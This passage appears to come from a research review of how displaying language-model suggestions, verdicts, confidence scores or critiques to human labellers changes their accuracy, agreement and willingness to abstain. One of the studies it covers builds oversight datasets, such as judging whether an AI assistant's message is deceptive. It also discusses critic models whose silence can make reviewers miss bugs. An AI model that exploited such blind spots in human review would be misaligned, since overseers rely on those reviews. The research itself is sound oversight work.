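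Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, found that people supplied the variety that models lacked. They asked language models to judge whether news headlines were genuine, a question people had already answered in an earlier experiment. Some headlines had groups such as men and women swapped. Averaging several models' answers could make social bias worse, whereas groups that mixed people and models were more accurate and had almost no bias. The people had answered separately from the models, so this finding supports combining their answers rather than showing raters the models' answers.

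### When raters can see the models disagree

A list of several models' answers does have one advantage over a single suggestion, which is that it can warn the rater of a dispute. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often this would happen with $K$ independent advisers who are each right with probability $p$ on a two-label question. They call the panel split if each side has at least two votes. With $q = 1-p$, the probability of a split is

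$$1 - p^K - q^K - Kp^{K-1}q - Kpq^{K-1}$$

With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the rater sees a split on 61% of items. If the advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to be split than to have a correct majority. At 70%, this first happens with 14 advisers. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so this doesn't mean that the majority is unreliable. Sasahara and colleagues don't use the threshold to recommend one display over another.

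In this model, the majority's chance of being right depends on its margin. If advisers are each 70% accurate, an 8–6 vote gives the majority an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as a 2–0 vote. This assumes that the advisers' errors are independent. When models share errors, a unanimous panel deserves much less trust than the formula suggests, as Kohli's results showed.

People seem to trust unanimous panels. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people in Japan make predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each person answered, read the predictions and explanations of one, three or five simple AI models, and answered again. Every model was right 70% of the time. On the income questions, final accuracy was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one. Five models gave no significant gain over one.

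On the income questions, people who began with the right answer and then saw three models' answers kept their own 60% of the time when two of the models agreed on a wrong answer, and 21% of the time when all three did. These two cases came from different questions, which may account for part of the gap. But the two other tasks showed the same pattern.

### No direct test of full against aggregated displays

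No published experiment seems to have given some raters a list of model answers and others a summary of the same answers. Tsuchiya and Baba always showed the answers one by one. Jain and colleagues showed the share of samples that agreed, but never the samples themselves. Jayles and colleagues compared both formats, but the answers came from other people rather than a model. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare displays of individual verdicts, verdicts with a vote margin, and a single reconciled answer.

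Applying the regimes to model suggestions is therefore an inference. In the most relevant evidence, people followed a summary of one another's estimates more than a list of them, which suggests that raters would do the same with a model's answers. Labels could easily be different, because a list of ten identical verdicts may persuade raters more than the words "10 of 10". A developer who already samples a model several times per item could test this with little extra work by showing the list to some raters and the count to others, while a third group labels the same items blind.

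## What raters do when shown a model's labels

When raters see a model's labels, they choose those labels much more often. The clearest measurement comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment at MIT with 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations. Groups of five raters who saw GPT-4's suggested labels endorsed about twice as many of them as groups who didn't see them. The task had no objectively right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the labels got worse. Older studies of grammatical labelling did have answer keys, and in most of them suggestions saved a lot of time with little or no loss of accuracy for individual raters.

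### Tagging themes in conversations

The raters read excerpts of about 600 characters from recorded community conversations. In the main dataset, New Yorkers talked about the help they received during the COVID-19 pandemic and how they decided whether to get vaccinated. For each of 200 excerpts, five raters ticked any of 20 tags that applied, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on a health decision. Each rater saw only one version of the screen:

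- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw GPT-4's tags listed under the excerpt as "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- A fourth group saw GPT-4's tags already highlighted among the options.

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's tags the five raters had also given. They did this three times, requiring more raters to agree each time.

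| Raters who had to give the tag | Blind | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three displays. Pre-highlighting, the strongest display, also made unanimity most common, producing the 38% at full consensus. Raters found the tags about as helpful whether or not they were told that the tags came from an AI. Listed suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% overlap at three of five.

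These figures also give a rough copying rate. The average number of raters who gave a suggested tag equals the sum of the shares of tags given by at least one rater, at least two, and so on up to all five. The study reports the last three shares, and the other two must lie between the three-rater share and 100%. On average, a blind rater therefore gave between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's tags, and a rater with suggestions gave between 65% and 78%. If raters either copied a suggested tag or judged it as they would have done blind, they copied between about a quarter and two thirds of the time. The rate of one half in the earlier examples falls inside that range.

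The suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Blind raters spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, while raters with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. Part of the difference may be because the assisted raters also answered a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Assisted raters reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than the blind group did, with small to medium effects. Their actual understanding was no different, as far as two simple check questions per person could measure it.

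### The same model, scored against two answer keys

When developers test a model against human labels, they call those labels the "ground truth". A common score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's tags that are in the ground truth) with recall (the share of the ground truth's tags that the model gave):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

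GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of the blind raters, and 0.79 when scored against those of raters who had seen its listed suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both tests, and only the raters' labels differed. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

Raters can inflate a model's F1 score both by adding tags and by leaving them out. Suppose a model gives a tag to 10 excerpts, blind raters also give it to 10, and the two sets share five. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If raters who see the suggestions accept three more of the model's tags, the ground truth has 13 tags, eight of them shared, and F1 rises to 0.70. If they also leave out two tags they would have given blind, because the model didn't suggest them, F1 reaches 0.76.

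If a team asks people to review a model's labels and later uses the reviewed labels as a test set, it is unintentionally grading the model on answers the model supplied.

Linguists had already measured this inflation in parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. Trained students made one key by correcting a human annotation and the other two by correcting the output of two parsers, one for each key, without knowing which source they were correcting. One parser matched 82.3% of the human-based key and 89.2% of the key made from its own output. The second parser also matched more of the first parser's key (84.9%) than of the human-based key (82.1%).

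So an answer key that one model has influenced can make other models look better too. This probably applies to language models. In the MIT data, Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model's F1 against blind raters' labels.

The effect also matters to anyone who counts the labels to learn about the speakers. Blind raters found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of the three personal motivations. Raters who saw GPT-4's listed tags found 19, putting data in a tie for second. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

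### Why more agreement doesn't mean better labels

Raters unanimously supported GPT-4's tags several times as often when they saw them, but showing raters the same suggestions would raise agreement whether the suggestions were good or bad. The researchers argue that agreement among assisted raters is reassuring only if the model understands the tags better than people do.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions might make raters' labels more accurate. A rater with 20 tags to consider could easily overlook one, and a suggestion might remind them of a theme that really is there. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have applied some tags more loosely than the raters would have on their own. The experiment shows that labels converged on the model's, but its data fit both explanations. The majority vote of raters who saw no suggestions isn't a reliable standard for accuracy, because agreement between such raters was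 only low to medium in a preliminary test. The experiment also used crowd workers, and experts who know the community might follow the suggestions less.

Berzak and colleagues had a further trained student rank the competing labels without knowing their source. Where the human-based and parser-based keys differed, these judges preferred the human-based label 57% to 64% of the time. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved one parser's label and the other parser disagreed, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had given the approved label. In this study, correcting a parser's output did lower quality, mainly because reviewers missed mistakes peculiar to that parser.

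### Earlier studies with answer keys

Most earlier work on pre-annotation is more favourable. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) built the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English labelled for grammar. Before starting, they had four annotators label each word's part of speech, either by hand or by correcting a program's output. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, studied the same task with two annotators and programs of varying quality. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had four annotators mark the structure of Czech sentences.

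| Study | Time by hand | Time correcting | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues | 44 min per 1,000 words | 20 min | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Fort and Sagot, annotator 1 | 7.5 min per 10 sentences | 2.5 min | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Fort and Sagot, annotator 2 | 11.5 min per 10 sentences | 2.5 min | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Mikulová and colleagues | Almost 1.7 times as long as correcting | – | 94.5% | 95.0% |

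The rows for Fort and Sagot use their best program, and the Czech difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. The Penn Treebank comparison probably overstates the benefit of correction somewhat. All four annotators labelled by hand first, so they had more practice when they came to correct, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting but only six of labelling by hand.

Even so, these results are better than the simple copying model allows. If raters copied at random, their accuracy would fall between the program's and what they achieve alone. The Penn Treebank program was wrong on 9.6% of words and annotators working alone on 5.4%, but annotators correcting the program's labels were wrong on only 4.0%. They must have accepted correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. That is much easier with parts of speech than with the themes of a conversation, because a trained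 person can usually see at a glance whether a word is a noun. This may also explain why correction saved so much time in these studies and none at MIT, where raters had to read the whole excerpt either way.

These accuracies are for individuals, but a committee's accuracy also depends on which errors remain. Fort and Sagot found that annotator 1 made scattered errors when working by hand, but made errors typical of the program when correcting its output, such as marking a past participle as an adjective. There were only a handful of these errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The same annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with a program that was right on only 81.6% of words, and the researchers attributed this to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they concentrated more when they worked without suggestions.

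Marcus and colleagues found that disagreement between annotators fell from 7.2% to 4.1% of words when the annotators corrected the program's labels. But they wrote that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity" of the corrections, so they checked accuracy separately.

### The errors that raters miss

*Bias in the Loop* studied a larger and less specialised group, 2,784 online workers who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Raters caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures count, even though the rules were on the screen.

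Majority voting would widen this gap. If five raters judged independently at these rates, a majority would catch 92% to 96% of the easier errors but only about 18% of the rule-based ones. However, all the raters saw the suggestions, so we can't tell how many items they would have got wrong without them. Some items were hard in themselves. On one table, only 21% of raters accepted a correct suggestion.

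Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of raters made no difference. Asking raters to type in the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones. Raters who had expressed a favourable view of AI and automation a week earlier missed more errors than sceptical raters did. A committee of people who all like AI may therefore be a weaker check than its size suggests.

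### Preference comparisons

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly shows some raters a model's preferred response, and others no suggestion, before they choose between two chatbot replies. This gap is important because reward models learn mostly from such comparisons. In related work, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that language models guided by human-checked examples matched its gold labels more often than language models or people did alone. This result supports combining human and model judgment, but provides little evidence about what raters do after seeing a suggestion.

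The project's annotators often saw pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained people couldn't confidently pick the better answer. This makes comparisons look more like the MIT tagging task than like part-of-speech tagging, so raters would probably rely heavily on suggestions when a pair is close. Comparing two computer programs might be more like the grammar studies, because a rater can run the programs.

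### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Raters should be able to say when they can't tell, but seeing a model's suggestions may discourage them from doing so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, most or all of them in the United States. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that participants could not sensibly delegate to it.

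In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the last experiment, which is closest to a labelling screen, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined |
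|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI answer shown | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

People must also have given up answers they would have got right alone, because filling in blanks with wrong answers can't reduce the number of right ones. Financial incentives helped a little, but people who saw the AI's answers still lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with less than one cent for people without AI.

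One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI averaged 30 and got 28% of answers right, while people with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right. The AI group's extra confidence was entirely unjustified, whereas the Zürich students' was partly justified because their individual answers had improved.

The lost "don't know" answers would have been useful to a labelling project. Suppose a developer sends an item to an expert whenever at least one of five raters declines to label it. If each rater independently declines 35% of the time, 88% of items reach the expert, compared with 5% if each declines 1% of the time.

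The effect on real labelling is probably smaller. Raters normally have the item in front of them, whereas these participants had to remember a film, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that was usually right. Fewer people would need to decline with a reliable model, but the developer still needs them to decline on the items where the model fails, and these results give some reason to doubt that they would.

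### Raters who consult a chatbot unasked

Hiding the model's answer doesn't ensure that raters work without one, because they can open a chatbot in another window. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in this survey.

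These figures show how many researchers noticed the problem, not how many workers cause it. The survey cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific said they had used them for open-ended questions. There seems to be no current figure for labelling tasks. The rate could be lower, since ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph. But cheating would also be harder to spot, because a ticked box has no writing style, and the researchers most often recognised AI answers by their style and by how fast they arrived.

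If raters also copied a model's labels about a third of the time, their majority vote could become much less accurate on the items the model gets wrong. Suppose five raters are each 75% accurate on their own, and each copies the same chatbot, which is right 88% of the time, on a third of items. Their majority vote would be right on 90.9% of all items, slightly more than the 89.6% it would reach if none of them saw the chatbot's answers. On the items the chatbot gets wrong, however, the vote's accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 50%. The drop would be smaller if the raters used different chatbots, although different models share many of their mistakes.

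Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers, 41 had expected them, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions. Most had used warnings or attention checks, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether warnings work, and that warnings may prompt workers to use AI. Blocking copy and paste does little to stop workers from using AI for labels, because they can photograph the screen, show it to a model, and tick the box by hand.

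Hidden chatbot use may also have led the MIT researchers to underestimate the effect of showing suggestions. Their blind raters came from Prolific too, and if some of them consulted a chatbot, their labels were already closer to GPT-4's than unaided labels would have been.

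## Which part of the model's output raters see: evidence, verdict or confidence

A fact-checking model can produce a verdict, a confidence score, its reasoning and the sources it found, and a labelling tool can show raters only some of these. Jain and colleagues compared nine such displays with blind labelling. On items the model got wrong, raters did much worse when they saw its verdict and reasoning, but no worse when they saw only its search results and quotations. The quotations may have made raters more accurate, but this is less certain, and any benefit disappeared once raters had more practice.

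### Sending people only the uncertain items

The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. On average, about 33 of the 50 outputs per sentence passed the format check. Every verdict on these sentences was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so the confidence score is the share of passing outputs that gave the more common verdict. If 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the score would be 61%. A display of this score therefore aggregates many verdicts, although they all come from one model.

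The researchers also tried accepting the model's verdict only when its confidence score was above 62% and using the majority vote of blind raters for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The combined labels were 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. The researchers chose the threshold on the same data, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, though a range of thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the model alone.

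This kind of routing needs a confidence score that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

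Routing also changes what a suggestion can do for raters, because they receive only the items where the model is least reliable.

### Nine ways to show the same output

In the main comparison, each condition had about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. One group saw none of the model's output. Another saw only the model's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotations the model had selected, which the researchers call evidence. Six more groups saw the evidence in different combinations with the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw a "debate", two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

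Apart from the debate, the material on screen came from a single output, the highest-scoring one that gave the majority verdict. A rater who read the case for "accurate" therefore never saw the arguments in the 13 outputs that gave a different verdict. The screens included a warning that the information could be misleading.

The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence items. The approximate figures follow from the study's averages and regression results.

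| What raters saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | About 78% or more | About 53–57% |
| Verdict and confidence | About 78% or more | About 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 45% |

Seeing the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for blind raters, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who looked only at those two averages would miss the loss of accuracy where the model was wrong.

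Showing raters evidence without reasoning or a verdict raised their accuracy by eight points where the model was right and did not detectably lower it where the model was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine displays. Neither search results alone nor the debate detectably helped or harmed raters. The debate showed twice as much text as any other display, so raters may have ignored it.

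The estimated harm from showing raters a verdict with a confidence score was about eight or nine points, which narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated harm from a verdict alone was between about four and eight points, which narrowly missed it. The true effects may be almost the same, so the lack of a significant result doesn't mean that a verdict alone is safe.

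### How solid are these results?

The harm from showing reasoning with a verdict is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The harm was highly significant whether or not the screen included a confidence score, and it appeared again in an experiment where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised blind raters' accuracy on the items the model got wrong from about 61% to 67%. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were right on only about 40% of those items.

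The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but with nine displays tested, there is a fair chance that one would do this well by luck. When raters were offered a bonus, those who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time and blind raters 68.9%, and the difference was no longer significant.

Evidence did no harm, which is also a little surprising because the quotations came from an output with the wrong verdict. But a model can find good sources and misread them, and a rater who sees only the sources can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted items by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence. If the model had found only one-sided sources, showing them might have misled everyone.

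Another fact-checking experiment suggests that reasoning might make over-reliance worse because a fluent explanation may partly replace checking. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people a model's verdict and certainty on eight claims each, with the underlying documents one click away. Some people also saw a written explanation. People in every group named the documents as the most useful source of information, but they used them less when they had an explanation to read. Participants decided whether to use the model's prediction or do more research, so the results don't directly show how often they would have labelled a claim wrongly.

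The researchers chose that task after a small pilot in which people had unlimited time to judge whether claims were true. Several read the documents so closely that they ignored the model, so the researchers reworded the question and set a five-minute limit. Raters with enough time and a direct question may therefore rely less on the verdict they are shown than these experiments suggest. However, a developer who shows suggestions to save money is unlikely to give raters unlimited time.

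### From one rater to a committee

These accuracies are for individual raters. To estimate how accurate a vote of five raters would be, we split the items by whether the model's verdict is right and assume that, within each group, raters make errors independently and all items are equally hard. The method is the same as in the copying model, but uses the measured accuracies.

| What raters saw | One rater | Majority of five |
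|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 80% |
| Search results and evidence | 73% | 86% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 75% |

Showing raters the model's reasoning and verdict makes a single rater slightly more accurate but a committee about four percentage points less accurate. On the items the model gets wrong, the committee's accuracy falls from 71% to 41%, because most of its members are now wrong. Real committees would score lower than all of these figures, since some sentences are hard for everyone.

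The researchers later collected more ratings with evidence on the screen, enough to take actual majority votes. On the 280 items, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and the majority vote was 84.5% accurate. Voting would not have improved accuracy if the raters had all made the same mistakes. Three fully independent raters with the same individual accuracy would also reach 84.5%, and five would reach about 90%. The votes probably used about five ratings per item, so the raters' errors were partly shared but far from identical.

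The study's figures can't show whether raters who see evidence are as independent as blind raters. Across all 1,918 sentences, majority voting improved blind labels by 5.5 points in the main results but by 9.6 in the appendix, which gives a different accuracy for the same vote. With evidence, voting improved labels by 9.4 points, which is much more than the first blind figure but about the same as the second.

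### What happened when raters had more practice

Using the evidence-assisted votes for the 280 low-confidence items raised the accuracy of the whole routing scheme from 89.3% to 91.3%, which is the study's headline result. But the two groups of raters also differed in experience. The blind ratings came from the first round, while the evidence round was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of its raters already had practice.

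A third round compared four displays at the same time, using people from the same pool. Blind raters' individual accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. In the same routing scheme, their majority vote brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, even with only 3.6 ratings per item, fewer than in the earlier rounds. Half of the headline gain therefore appeared without any assistance.

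The table shows the routing scheme's accuracy in the third round when people's share of the work came from single ratings or from majority votes. The last two rows use the thresholds that worked best for those displays.

| What raters saw | Single ratings | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% | 89.7% |
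| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 89.0% | 89.2% |

Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, but the full display with confidence reduced individual accuracy on the 280 items from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting assistance as their raters improve.

The table also gives a better comparison of independence than the earlier rounds, because all four groups worked at the same time with the same number of ratings. Voting added 0.6 points for blind raters and for raters with evidence, but only 0.2 for raters with the full display, even though the higher threshold for that display sent more items to people. We'd expect this if a displayed verdict makes raters' errors more alike and displayed evidence mostly doesn't. But the 0.4-point difference is only about eight sentences, and the study doesn't test whether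 it is significant. The pattern agrees with the calculation for five raters but isn't strong evidence by itself.

The practised raters may also differ from those on many real projects. New crowd workers hired for a short job are more like the raters in the second round, whom evidence seemed to help. A developer with a trained, long-term team would have little reason to expect a benefit from showing them the same evidence.

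### Showing several answers instead of one

A tool could show raters several answers, so that they know there is an alternative. Xu and colleagues tried this on 191 items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, giving people its two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's top answer was right and by 5.3 points, which wasn't significant, where it was wrong. So people mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions.

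This result is better than most of the fact-checking displays achieved, but it may not hold across tasks. In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), committees corrected 36.7% of a model's errors when blind and 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers, even without the model's confidence.

When the answers come from several models, people respond strongly to how much the models agree. Besides the income questions, Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. People's final answers were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on the income and dating tasks, but not on the reoffending task. Five advisers gave no significant gain over one on either the dating or the reoffending task.

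The problem with five advisers seems to arise when they disagree with each other. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to the majority's answer.

| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

On all three tasks, people's answers became more accurate after they saw a 4–1 vote, but not after a 3–2 vote. People also became more confident after a unanimous vote. Their confidence fell after a 3–2 vote, and the drop was significant on two of the tasks.

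A unanimous panel is usually more likely to be right than a divided one, so people should give it more weight. But they gave it too much, as the income task shows in cases where the panel of three was wrong. Suppose five raters would all have been right on their own, and each independently keeps that answer at the rates found in that task. Those rates were 60% after seeing a divided panel and 21% after seeing a unanimous one. The majority of the five would then be right 68% of the time with the divided panel and 7% of the time with the unanimous one.

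The advisers were also less independent than they looked. Each was a decision tree, a simple model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. All the trees on a task came from the same 500 training cases, which people could not have learned from the screen.

Tsuchiya and Baba believe that people were responding to social pressure as well as treating agreement as evidence. Their evidence for social pressure is weak. They compared switching with people's feelings of pressure and views of the AI's intelligence, and three of the 18 correlations were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. In a second experiment with 88 new participants, they gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or switching, although advisers who seem more human might be expected to create more social pressure.

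Everyone in these experiments answered before seeing any advice. Raters who see the panel's answers first have no answer of their own to defend, so they might follow a unanimous panel even more often.

### Critiques of a response

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who built OpenAI's CriticGPT, ran the best-known experiment with model-written critiques, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid experienced contractors, from the same pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, to review code containing known bugs. Some started with an empty form and others with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. A review took about 50 minutes.

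Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked without it. The assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones. This suggests people are better at rejecting a false criticism than at noticing what the model missed. If several raters start from the same critique, they could all overlook the same bug.

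In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the example with the critique available, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples. CriticGPT probably found many real errors, but these figures can't show how many. The 24% comes only from examples CriticGPT had flagged, and there was no answer key to check whether the critiques had persuaded reviewers of problems that weren't there.

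McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may add "new consistent biases in labels" even as they remove human ones. They didn't compare a model trained on assisted labels with one trained on unassisted labels, because it would have been too expensive. They evaluated reviews individually, so the experiment doesn't show how critiques affect a committee.

OpenAI has since moved to a different kind of critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their newer reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, and programmers use it on real work. It reports fewer possible problems so that more of its reports are right, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Within OpenAI, programmers change their code after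 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

A critic that comments less often gives people fewer false claims to follow but leaves more real problems unmentioned. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as proof that code is safe. The students in Skitka's flight simulator made this kind of mistake when they missed events that their aid failed to announce. For training, OpenAI uses separate automated checks, where more false alarms are acceptable because no person has to read them.

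### Hiding the verdict matters more than how it is summarised

The fact-checking study allows a rough comparison between adding a confidence score, which summarizes the model's votes, and removing the model's reasoning and verdict. When raters saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict, adding the confidence score changed their accuracy from 86% to 84% on items the model got right and made little difference on items it got wrong. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy on the items the model got wrong from about 45% to 64%.

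Removing only the verdict probably isn't enough, because a rater can usually tell from the reasoning what the model concluded. Displays with reasoning but no verdict did no significant harm, but raters' estimated accuracy with them was still only about 53% to 57% on the items the model got wrong.

Confidence scores may matter more on other items. All of these 280 items had a score of 62% or less, and raters who saw the score knew the model could easily be wrong. They still followed the verdict too often, so a low score is a poor safeguard. A score of 98% might well persuade them much more, as unanimous panels did in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments.

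Hiding the verdict also makes raters less likely to agree with the model when it is right. If raters' accuracies stayed as they are in the table whatever the model's overall accuracy, a single rater would do better with reasoning and a verdict than with evidence alone once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. For a majority of five, the model would have to be right more than about 89% of the time. The model in this study was about 92% accurate on the sentences above the confidence threshold, so showing its verdict might have improved a committee's labels there. But the developer could also accept the model's verdict on those sentences without paying anyone to check it, as the routing scheme does.

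## Measuring whether raters repeat the model's mistakes

Overall accuracy and agreement between raters can both rise even when raters adopt the model's mistakes. To detect this, a developer can measure raters' accuracy separately on items the model got right and items it got wrong, then compare each result with the accuracy of raters who didn't see the model's answers.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the model is right

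Shi and colleagues define the two basic measures as people's accuracy on items the model gets wrong ($q_0$) and on items it gets right ($q_1$). Copying the model's answers lowers $q_0$ and raises $q_1$.

They use "opportunity" to mean the share of all items on which people are right and the model is wrong, because a human answer could correct the model on these items. If the model is right on a share $a$ of items, the opportunity is $(1-a)\,q_0$.

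Their last measure, excess joint error, compares how often people and the model are both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated:

$$C = \Pr(\text{both wrong}) - \Pr(\text{people wrong})\Pr(\text{model wrong})$$

This is the covariance between the two sets of errors, and it equals $a(1-a)(q_1-q_0)$. It is zero when people do equally well whether or not the model is right. Because of the factor $a(1-a)$, values are comparable only for the same model on the same items.

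Suppose a model gets 880 of 1,000 items right. Blind raters are right on 75% of those and on 60% of the other 120. If raters who see the model's suggestions copy them a quarter of the time, the results are as follows.

| Per 1,000 items | Blind | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 732 | 769 |
| Rater right, model right | 660 (q₁ = 75%) | 715 (q₁ = 81%) |
| Rater right, model wrong | 72 (q₀ = 60%) | 54 (q₀ = 45%) |
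| Both wrong | 48 | 66 |
| Both wrong if errors were unrelated | 32 | 28 |
| Excess joint error | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The suggestions add 37 correct labels overall, but raters now correct 18 fewer of the model's mistakes.

Developers also need $q_1$ to detect under-reliance. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses data in which AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though the workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the optimal weight.

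### Results from eight datasets

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them related to overseeing AI. For instance, people judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction as unsafe. Each item got three ratings in each of three conditions, and the committee label was the plurality vote. The researchers chose datasets that were hard for models, so the models were wrong on more than a third of the items.

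One group of raters labeled without seeing any model answers. Another saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, with a short reason for each but not the model's confidence. For the third group, Gemini 3 Flash split each task into smaller questions, pre-filled the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Committee result | Blind, against Sonnet | Three candidates from Sonnet | Blind, against Gemini | Subtasks from Gemini |
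|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| q₀ | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
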